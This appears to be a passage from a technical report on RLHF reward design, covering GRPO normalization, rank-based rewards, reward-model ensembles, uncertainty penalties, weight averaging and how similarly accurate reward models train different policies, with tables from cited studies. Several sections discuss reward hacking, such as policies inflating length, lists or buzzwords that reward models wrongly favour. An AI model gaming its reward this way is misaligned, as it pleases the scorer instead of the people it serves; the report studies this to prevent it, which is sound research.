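| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better), with → without division | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.779 → 0.687 | −2.13 → −1.54 | 10 → 13 |
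| Brier score | 0.763 → 0.673 | −2.01 → −1.52 | 121 → 3 |

The first pair is the cleaner comparison, since invalid outputs explain part of the difference in the second. On forecasts that were valid in both runs, the probabilities were again significantly worse with standardization, but how often the top-rated outcome occurred didn't differ significantly. The standardized runs had become overconfident. Dividing by the standard deviation kept the ranking of forecasts within each group but changed the groups' relative weights, which caused the damage.

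### How averaged rewards made a run diverge

Rewards with many possible values are more vulnerable to the division than rewards of 0 or 1. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to answer Reddit users' requests for film recommendations. A model wrote eight lists of 20 titles for each request, and GRPO compared the lists at each position. In one version, the reward for a title was the share of people replying to the request who had named it.

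If 40 people replied and only one of them named a title, that title gets a reward of 0.025. Suppose one of the eight lists has this title in a given position and the others have titles that nobody named. The standard deviation of the rewards is then so small that dividing by it gives the title an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if all 40 people had named it, so normalization amplifies one person's suggestion 40 times. Rewards of 0 or 1 can't cause this much amplification, because in a group of eight their nonzero standard deviation lies between 0.354 and 0.535. Dividing by it changes the relative weight of two groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

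A Llama-3.2-3B run that used the averaged reward and GRPO's division became unstable after about 850 steps. Its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47, and its outputs grew from 150 tokens to more than 400. A run with the same averaged reward and a whole-batch scale kept improving, though its KL divergence spiked several times. A run that kept GRPO's division but used a 0-or-1 reward, based on one person's reply at a time, stayed stable.

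Li, Jiang and colleagues call this a worst case, and their later results support that description. They added a control on list length and trained Qwen3.5-2B with the averaged reward and GRPO's division, using three random seeds. Two runs were stable, and the third had one brief spike in KL divergence. On average, the three runs recommended titles as well as runs that gave a reward of 1 for any title at least one person had named. In the comparison with a whole-batch scale, dividing by the group's standard deviation raised recall, the share of people's suggestions that the list contained, by 0.58 percentage points. The division can therefore help on balance, even with rewards prone to this kind of amplification.

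### Rewards built from rankings

Replacing scores with ranks is the most extreme form of normalization, since it keeps only the order of the responses. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses ranks with generative reward models, which write out a judgement of which of two responses is better instead of giving each a score. Developers often turn these judgements into scores by taking the probability of the word that names the winner. But after the model has reasoned to a verdict, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, so it is a poor measure of how much better one response is than the other.

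RRC instead scores each response by how many comparisons it wins. In one version, each response is compared with the others in its group. If the judgements are consistent, the counts in a group of three are always 0, 1 and 2, and GRPO turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. All five reward models in the made-up example from the start of the report would train identical policies under this version, because they agree on every comparison. In the other version, each response is compared with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from a reference policy, so the count approximates the response's quantile among that policy's responses.

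Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared these rewards by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The reward models were all the same size and were trained on the same preference labels, but the generative ones were also trained on the annotators' written reasons.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score from a conventional reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% |
| Probability of beating one reference response | 35.8% | 7.8% |
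| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% |
| Wins over anchors, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 11.2% |

Counting wins worked better, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discarding the gaps between scores. The probability-based reward uses one comparison per response, while the win counts combine several, which averages out errors in the judgements. A fairer test would convert one set of trustworthy scores to ranks and train one policy on each version.

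Wang, Zhu and colleagues want reward differences to reflect how much better one response is than another, and argue that win counts achieve this. Win counts within a group do so only weakly, because neighbours in a consistent ranking always differ by one win, whether the real difference is a typo or a dangerous error. When responses are compared with anchors instead, the difference in wins reflects how many reference responses fall between the two, which measures rarity rather than value.

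In exchange, ranks are robust. An extreme score counts for no more than first place, and errors in scale or calibration have no effect. Near-ties are still a problem, since a meaningless difference of 0.01 moves a response up a full place.

Wins within a group always add up to the same total, so the average reward can't rise however much the policy improves. Training still works, because GRPO credits each response for beating the others, but the reward curve doesn't show progress. If responses are compared with fixed anchors instead, the average can rise as the policy improves. Gao and colleagues show that subtracting the group's mean strengthens the training signal from within-group wins by a factor of $K/(K-1)$.

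### Which differences survive

The table shows which differences between two reward models with the same ranking remain after each kind of normalization. It covers algorithms that apply the KL penalty separately. A per-prompt offset that remains doesn't change the average direction of the updates, but it adds noise to them unless a later baseline removes it.

| Normalization | Per-prompt offset | Overall scale | Scale that varies by prompt | Relative gaps | Long tails |
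|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset and scale per reward model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running mean and standard deviation | Yes | No, once the statistics settle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole-batch mean and standard deviation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Per-prompt centring (RLOO, Dr. GRPO) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Per-prompt centring, then a whole-batch scale | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
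| GRPO, three or more responses | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| GRPO, two responses | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ranks or quantiles | No | No | No | No | No |

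## What does disagreement within an ensemble show, and how should its scores be combined?

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines into one reward. Disagreement among its members about a response shows that the preference data doesn't determine how good that response is, but members that agree may all be making the same mistake. The combined reward depends on the numerical values of each member's scores as well as their order, so a difference in scale or offset that would be harmless in a single reward model can change which response the ensemble ranks first.

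### Equal accuracy but different rankings

For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of nearly equal accuracy by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained T5 language models five times. The three sizes ranged from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

They then sampled new responses from the starting policy and checked how often two reward models picked the same response as the best. The ranges below cover both tasks and all three sizes.

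| Responses to choose from | Agreement, different pretraining runs | Agreement, same pretraining run | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78–81% | 86–90% | 50% |
| 16 | 39–45% | 55–70% | 6% |
| 32 | 32–37% | 47–64% | 3% |

These reward models were equally accurate, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which response was better in about a fifth of new pairs. They could therefore train different policies even if their scores had the same scale and spacing.

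The models also overrated the responses they had picked. With the largest summarization models, picking the best of 64 responses raised the average score by 2.21 points when the same model did the picking and the scoring. The gain was 1.96 points when other models from the same pretraining run scored the responses, and 1.68 points, about a quarter less than 2.21, when models from different pretraining runs did.

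The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning progressed. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the summarization policy and compared how the reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, particularly with a weak KL penalty, and it was lower between reward models from different pretraining runs. Some of the fall may have occurred because a policy's responses often become more alike during training, which makes them harder to rank.

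### Disagreement about order and about gap size

Rank correlation and the choice of the best response depend only on the order of the responses. Many other studies measure disagreement by the variance of the members' scores, which mixes disagreement about order with disagreement about the size of the gaps between scores.

Suppose two reward models both score response Q at 0. If they score response P at 1 and 3, they agree that P is better and differ only on how much better. If they score P at −1 and 1, they disagree about which response is better. The variance of P's score is 1 in both cases.

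The variance between members can also grow without any new disagreement about how to rank responses. If one member's scores are always 1.2 times another's, the variance is nine times as large for a response they score at 3 and 3.6 as for one they score at 1 and 1.2. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO on the average score of five reward models, and the variance between the members nearly tripled during training. This increase could mean that the policy found responses that one member overrated, or only that it found responses that all five scored highly.

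In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) had ten reward models score the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench. The variance of the ten scores for a response averaged more than 4 in each part, so the standard deviation was typically about 2 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, increasing the gap between two responses' scores from 0 to 2 raises the implied preference from 50% to 88%. The gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially between models, so the models' scores differed by more than a constant offset. The differences could still be partly due to scale, which would leave the order of the responses unchanged.

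The ten models were less independent than the paper's description suggests. Banerjee and colleagues trained a single reward model based on Gemma-2B, froze everything except its output layer, added nine more output layers with random starting weights, and trained all ten for half a pass through the data. With the rest of the network frozen, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in each output layer's weights. If the loss has a minimum, full training would give all ten the same score gaps on the training pairs. Much of the variance may be left over from the random starting weights, so it isn't a good estimate of how much ten separately trained networks would differ.

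### Why scale and offset affect the combined ranking

A simple average gives more influence to members with larger gaps between their scores for the two responses. In this example, two models score P higher and a third scores Q higher.

| Reward model | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Average of the raw scores | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Average after dividing model 3's scores by 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

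The raw average is higher for Q. Dividing the third model's scores by 4 doesn't change its ranking of the responses, but it makes the average higher for P. The scale of a single reward model doesn't affect best-of-n, but the relative scales within an ensemble do.

Taking the minimum score makes the result depend on offsets too. Suppose one model scores P at 1 and Q at 0, while another scores P at 0 and Q at 2. Adding 5 to the second model's scores makes them 5 and 7, so the first model's scores are the minimum for both responses, and P wins. Subtracting 5 instead makes them −5 and −3, so the second model's scores are the minimum for both, and Q wins.

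To discourage such shifts, Eisenstein and colleagues add their penalty on the sum of each pair's scores to the Bradley-Terry loss $L$:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = L + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2, \qquad \eta = 0.01$$

The penalty is 0.01 times the square of the two scores' sum, so scores of 1 and −1 incur no penalty. Adding 5 to both gives 6 and 4, and a penalty of $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$. On new prompts, the members' offsets match only to the extent that the convention of scores summing to zero generalizes.

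The penalty doesn't put the members on a common scale, since scores of 3 and −3 also incur no penalty. A developer can fix that by temperature scaling each member, or by dividing each member's scores by their standard deviation within prompts on a shared set of responses.

The next table compares five ways to combine scores. The last column shows whether the combined score can rank P below Q even when every member ranks P above Q.

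| Combined score | Can one member's offset change the ranking? | Can one member's scale change the ranking? | Can it overrule a unanimous ensemble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | No | Yes | No |
| Median | Yes | Yes | No |
| Minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mean minus standard deviation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A penalty can reverse a ranking that every member agrees on. Suppose all five score Q at 0, four score P at 1, and the fifth scores P at 11. P's mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 4, so its combined score is −1, below Q's score of 0. P loses because of the fifth member's very high score. That may be sensible if the 11 is a sign that P is unlike anything in the training data, but not if the fifth member simply uses a larger scale.

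### Which combination works best?

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and used them to choose the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 dialogue responses. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy.

| Reward model or ensemble | Summarization, smallest models | Summarization, largest models | Dialogue, largest models |
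|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean, same pretraining run | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean, different pretraining runs | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Median, different pretraining runs | 71.5% | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation, different pretraining runs | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Minimum, different pretraining runs | 72.7% | 88.3% | 79.2% |

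All the ensembles beat the average single model. Taking the plain mean of the scores worked best with the largest models, while subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with the smallest. For summarization, using different pretraining runs improved the mean's results by 2 to 3 points, more than changing how the scores were combined usually did.

In reinforcement learning, combining scores also changes their scale. If two members give a pair gaps of 3 and −1, the mean gap is only 1, so at the same $\beta$ the reward moves the policy less. Eisenstein and colleagues allowed for this by training at several KL coefficients and comparing reward against KL divergence. Ensembles from different pretraining runs achieved higher reward at the same divergence, so their advantage didn't come only from a smaller reward scale.

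Those ensembles didn't always prevent reward hacking. With the smallest summarization reward models, lowering the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 cut the larger model's average score from −0.34 to −0.82 for the mean of five pretraining runs, and from −0.46 to −1.78 for single models.

Coste and colleagues found pessimistic rules more useful. Their five reward models shared a pretrained Pythia network and differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training pairs. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

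In best-of-n with reversed labels, the mean led to reward hacking as $n$ approached 12,500, while the minimum and the variance penalty didn't. But the practical difference was small. With 44-million-parameter reward models, responses chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty.

The choice of rule made more difference with PPO. With the smallest reward models and reversed labels, policies trained on the ensemble's mean score beat policies trained on single models in 50.8% of comparisons. The win rate was 57.9% with the minimum and 59.0% with the variance penalty. The standard deviations across the single models were about 3 to 4 points. The minimum and the variance penalty still needed a small KL coefficient of 0.01 to stop reward hacking completely. Single reward models needed 0.2, which noticeably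 lowered performance.

The two studies probably differ because their labels contain different kinds of error. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the errors didn't systematically favour any feature of the responses. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, and people's labels can consistently favour features such as length. Every member of an ensemble can learn the same bias from such labels, and then no rule for combining their scores will reveal it.

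### How large should the uncertainty penalty be?

Coste and colleagues subtracted $\lambda$ times the variance of the members' scores from their mean. If every member's scores triple, the mean triples but the variance grows ninefold, so $\lambda$ has to be divided by 3 to keep the penalty in the same proportion to the mean. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation doesn't require this adjustment, because the standard deviation triples along with the mean.

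Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty that adjusts to the scale. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards lower rewards, at a cost of $\beta$ per unit of KL divergence from the original distribution. For an ensemble with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the worst case is

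$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can hardly change anything and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Whether $\beta$ is large depends on the spread of the members' scores, and multiplying all the scores and $\beta$ by the same number multiplies $\tilde r$ by that number.

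The next table applies both versions to an ensemble in which four members score a response at 2 and one scores it at 0. The mean is 1.6 and the sample variance is 0.8.

| $\beta$ | Full formula | Mean minus variance divided by $2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −2.40 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the variance penalty puts the response far below the lowest score any member gave it. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, where finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. The variance is also hard to estimate in small ensembles, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

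Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical. For simplicity, they tie $\lambda$ to the KL coefficient $\beta$ by setting it to $1/(2\beta)$ by default, but they acknowledge that the two need not match. This default is far from the settings that have worked. With $\beta = 0.01$ it gives $\lambda = 50$, whereas Coste and colleagues got good results with $\lambda = 0.5$ and found that a range of values worked.

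Banerjee and colleagues use uncertainty differently. They leave the mean score alone and multiply the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its scores:

$$r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The policy can then move freely towards responses on which the members agree but is penalized more for moving towards disputed ones. Tripling all the scores would usually have the same effect as cutting $\beta$ to a third. Here it triples the reward but multiplies the penalty by nine, so the best policy stays closer to the starting one, as if $\beta$ had tripled.

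They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this penalty and 80 with an ordinary one, using the mean of their ten output layers as the reward. A larger reward model provided the ground truth.

| Result across 80 policies | Ordinary penalty | Variance-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average ground-truth reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of ground-truth reward between policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Share of policies worse than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

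The averages didn't differ significantly, so the benefit was greater reliability. But the ordinary penalty had a coefficient of 1, while the variances on RewardBench averaged more than 4. If the variances were similar in training, the new penalty was also several times stronger overall. Training with an ordinary penalty as strong on average as the new one would show how much of the benefit comes from targeting disputed responses.

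### Averaging weights instead of scores

A developer can also combine reward models by averaging their weights, which produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned reward models from a shared pretrained network with different data orders, hyperparameters and starting checkpoints, then averaged them. The shared pretraining keeps the weights close enough for the average to work. The method therefore can't combine models from different pretraining runs, which made the best ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

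If only the output layers differ, averaging weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging predictions, and a member with a larger scale has more influence in both cases. If the internal features also differ, the two methods give different scores. In a simplified model with very many members, Ramé and colleagues suppose that each training run learns to use a given feature with probability $p$. Averaging predictions gives the feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging the networks' weights gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$, because both the feature detector and the output layer have to include it. Switching from averaging predictions to averaging weights therefore lowers the weight of a feature that 90% of runs learn from 0.9 to 0.81, and that of a feature that 20% of runs learn from 0.2 to 0.04.

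Averaging the weights of an ensemble's members should suppress quirks that only a few of them learn, including memorized labelling errors. When Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels, a weight average of two models reproduced fewer of the false labels than an average of their predictions, and it was more accurate on summaries from new policies. With correct labels, the two methods were about equally accurate.

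In reinforcement learning, a policy trained on a weight average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single model. The same AI labeller produced the preference data and judged the comparisons, so they wouldn't reveal flaws that the reward models had learned from its labels. Policies trained on a weight average of two models were also better than those trained on the average of the two models' predictions, but Ramé and colleagues didn't test larger prediction ensembles because of the computing resources required. Averaging the weights of ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking but didn't raise peak performance.

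### Estimating uncertainty with one model

Running several large reward models takes a lot of memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from one model instead. The reward model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) predicts several quantiles of the rating that a response might receive. It uses the median as the score and a held-out dataset to set how wide an interval around the median must be to contain the true rating 90% of the time. Because the model learns from numerical ratings instead of pairs, its scores have no free offset.

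Such an interval measures something different from disagreement within an ensemble. If annotators' ratings of a certain kind of response vary widely, the interval should stay wide however much data the model has seen, but the members of an ensemble could still agree perfectly on the average rating.

Pan, Yang and colleagues use the intervals to change GRPO's advantages. They convert each interval's width into a noise variance $s_i^2$ and subtract the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores, which leaves an estimate of the real differences in quality, $s_{\text{signal}}^2$. The new advantage is

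$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s_{\text{signal}}^2}{s_{\text{signal}}^2 + s_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_{\text{signal}}}$$

If all the responses in a group are equally uncertain, this equals the ordinary GRPO advantage multiplied by $s_{\text{signal}}/s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. When noise accounts for 80% of the variance, the factor is about 0.45. The method therefore also shrinks the full-size updates that GRPO would otherwise make from noisy near-ties.

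In their example, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long, repetitive one full of buzzwords scores 20. The group's mean is 9, so GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the bad answer and 1 for the other three, the new advantages are about −0.22 for the good answer and +0.40 for the bad one. The push towards the bad answer is much weaker, but training still discourages the good one, because the inflated score of 20 counts fully towards the group's mean.

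Pan, Yang and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates by measuring how well each method predicted ratings on the half of the test data where that method's estimated uncertainty was lowest. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
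| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Quantile model with calibrated intervals | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The quantile model was better than the ensemble at identifying responses whose ratings it could predict accurately. The abstract also claims less reward hacking, but the reported results cover only prediction on existing datasets, and the paper leaves broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work. The guarantee behind the intervals assumes that new responses resemble the calibration data, which reinforcement learning makes less likely, so a narrow interval around a high score could still be wrong.

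### Errors that every member shares

A short calculation shows why disagreement can't reveal a shared error. Suppose each member's score has an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. For an ensemble of $K$ members,

$$\text{expected variance between members} = (1-\rho)\,s^2$$

$$\text{error variance of the mean} = \Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big)s^2$$

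When five members each have an error variance of $s^2 = 1$ and their errors are independent, the variance between members is 1, and averaging cuts the error variance to 0.2. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, the variance between members is only 0.1, but the error variance of the mean is 0.92. The second ensemble looks more certain but is much less accurate, and adding members can't bring the error variance of its mean below 0.9.

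Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors of this kind by examining what their policies wrote after training. In the dialogue data, about 8% of responses contained lists, whether preferred or rejected. After training, the share was roughly 50% for policies trained on three of the five members and for the policy trained on the whole ensemble. Summaries roughly doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the source text. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes false statements less likely but the summaries less informative.

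In each case the members agreed that these changes improved the responses, so taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement would have done little to discourage them. Weight averaging wouldn't have removed them either, since a feature that every run learns has $p = 1$ and keeps its full weight. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for responses unlike the training data, where all members extrapolate the same way. They think Monte Carlo dropout, which Viswanathan and colleagues used to decide which scores to merge, may have the same weakness.

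A judge model can also share the ensemble's errors. The larger T5 reward model that evaluated these policies was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was PaLM 2, which hadn't been trained on that data.

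## When reward models of similar accuracy each train a policy, how different are the results?

The results can be nearly identical or very different, depending on what else the reward models have in common. In one PPO comparison, nine reward models that scored 50 to 69 on a benchmark trained almost equally good policies, while five others that scored 66 to 73 helped the same policy much less. Policies can diverge even when the gaps between reward scores play no part, as they did in an experiment that gave the policy only verdicts on which response was better. One study of saturated rewards suggests that the spacing of scores also matters, but no study of separately trained reward models has isolated its effect.

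### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served as the ground truth for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. They used the same Llama model as the policy and optimized it against each reward model with best-of-n, using 1,280 samples per prompt, and with PPO without a KL penalty.

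They scored each result by comparing it with what the ground truth itself would have achieved:

$$\frac{J_G(\pi) - J_G(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J_G(\pi_G) - J_G(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $J_G$ is the average ground-truth reward, $\pi$ is the policy optimized against the reward model under test, and $\pi_G$ is the policy optimized directly against the ground truth. The ratio is 1 if both policies gain the same amount of ground-truth reward, 0 if $\pi$ gains none, and negative if $\pi$ loses reward.

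| Correlation between accuracy and result | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.66 means that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better result in 83% of pairs, and a correlation of 0.47 means that it did so in 73%. Reward models of nearly equal accuracy still gave widely varying results with both methods.

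Best-of-n depends only on how a reward model orders responses, so the variation in its results must come from different ranking errors. The weaker correlation under PPO could come partly from differences in how the reward models space their scores, but also from noise between runs and from ranking errors on responses that only a trained policy writes.

The 90 combinations also include comparisons at exactly equal accuracy. Reward model A agrees with B as often as B agrees with A, so accuracy is the same whichever is used as the ground truth. The results still differed when the roles were swapped, and Wen and colleagues saw more extreme values under PPO than under best-of-n. A policy optimized against A can therefore score much better on B than a policy optimized against B scores on A.

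They also tested whether calibration predicts these results. Expected calibration error had a Spearman correlation of only 0.17 with the best-of-n results and 0.06 with the PPO results. For accuracy on the same data, the correlations were about 0.66 and 0.67. This is only weak evidence that calibration is unimportant, because the overall scale of the scores doesn't change which response best-of-n picks or, when there is no KL penalty, which policy is best under PPO.

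Adding a KL penalty might have made the scale of the rewards matter, since flipped labels shrink the gaps that a reward model learns. If everyone agrees about a pair, flipping 5% of such labels gives a best-fitting gap of $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$, and flipping 15% gives 1.7. At the same $\beta$, the reward model trained on cleaner labels would push the policy further. The Spearman correlation was 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.48 with no penalty. However, the main experiment, which also had no penalty, had given 0.61 for the same reward models, so a change of 0.1 or 0.2 may be noise.

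### How much reward hacking should a given accuracy produce?

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply in the simplest case. Suppose the reward model's score is the ground-truth reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma^2$. For every point of reward that a policy gains on the reward model, the expected gain in ground-truth reward is

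$$d = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma^2}$$

They relate $d$ to accuracy numerically, but the relationship also has a simple closed form:

$$d = \sin^2\Big(\pi\big(\mathrm{acc} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\Big)$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the number, not the policy. At 75% accuracy, half of the apparent gain is real, and at 90% accuracy about nine tenths of it is. Accuracy alone would then determine how much reward hacking to expect.

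The real reward models didn't follow this curve closely. When the model trained with no flipped labels served as the ground truth, the ground-truth reward hardly fell, even under strong best-of-n selection. It fell noticeably when the model with 15% flipped labels was the ground truth, for nearly all the other reward models, including some with similar accuracy. Best-of-n depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, so the difference came from where the ranking errors lay. Errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most damage under strong selection, but overall accuracy doesn't weight them more heavily than other errors.

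### Policies can diverge without any score gaps

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used online DPO to train Qwen3 models to write stories, with no score gaps in the training signal. At each step, the policy writes two stories for a prompt, a judge model picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The judge returns only "A" or "B", so a slight preference has the same effect as a strong one.

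One study compared two kinds of judge, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-Only" judges give a verdict immediately, and "Thinking" judges reason first. A 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the training labels for both and evaluated the finished policies. At every size, the Thinking judges agreed with this larger judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet the Answer-Only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, whether measured by peak rating or the average of the top five.

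When the judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the Answer-Only judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961, and the one trained by the Thinking judge peaked at 803. On the usual Elo scale, a 158-point lead means winning about 71% of comparisons. By step 460, the policy trained by the Thinking judge had fallen to 501. Judge training had raised the Thinking model's accuracy from 60% to 83%, yet a policy trained by the same model before judge training was rated higher, at 542.

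Score gaps can't explain these differences, but the choice of evaluator might. The evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter Answer-Only judge, was trained by the same method as the smaller Answer-Only judges, so it may share some of their preferences. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, so reasoning before the verdict may not be why the Thinking judges were less useful.

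Raychev and colleagues also used the verdicts to filter the training data. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Two equally accurate judges could therefore leave the policy with different training data.

### Did moderate accuracy work best?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They report that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by saving each reward model at many points during its training.

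| Task | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the reward model used for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy in all three tasks and at all three policy sizes. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

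The evidence doesn't establish that moderately accurate reward models train the best policies. The evaluators were hardly more accurate than the best reward models used in training, so they may have missed real improvements. The listed settings also include only one random seed. If accuracy made no difference, the most accurate of ten reward models would train the best policy only one time in ten, by chance.

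Reward variance doesn't explain the pattern either. With the smallest policy, the reward model that produced the best result gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. The listed settings also fix the reward at ±0.3 for relevance and ±0.5 for factuality, with the sign depending on the classifier's verdict. The classifier's confidence didn't affect the reward, so for those two tasks the difference in results must have come from which verdicts it gave, or from chance.

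### Seventeen reward models for one policy

Malik and colleagues ran a broader comparison with modern models while building RewardBench 2. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model at an early stage of its fine-tuning, with PPO and a $\beta$ of 0.05. The PPO column gives the best checkpoint's average score on nine tasks, across a range of training settings. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data as many of the reward models scored 60.3. For the best-of-16 column, the starting policy generated 16 responses to each prompt from a partly different set of tasks, so scores in the two columns are not directly comparable.

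| No. | Starting network | Preference data | Learning rate, epochs | RewardBench 2 | PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 8B RL | Skywork + Tulu | 1e-6, 2 | 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| 2 | Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork + Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Tulu 8B RL | Skywork + Tulu | 1e-6, 1 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 4 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| 5 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 1e-6, 2 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 52.2 |
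| 6 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 1e-6, 3 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 51.2 |
| 7 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 53.0 |
| 8 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 2e-5, 1 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 51.5 |
| 9 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 2e-5, 3 | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| 10 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 2e-5, 1 | 42.0 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| 11 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 1e-6, 1 | 21.9 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| 12 | Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 3e-6, 1 | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
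| 13 | Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork + Tulu | 3e-6, 1 | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
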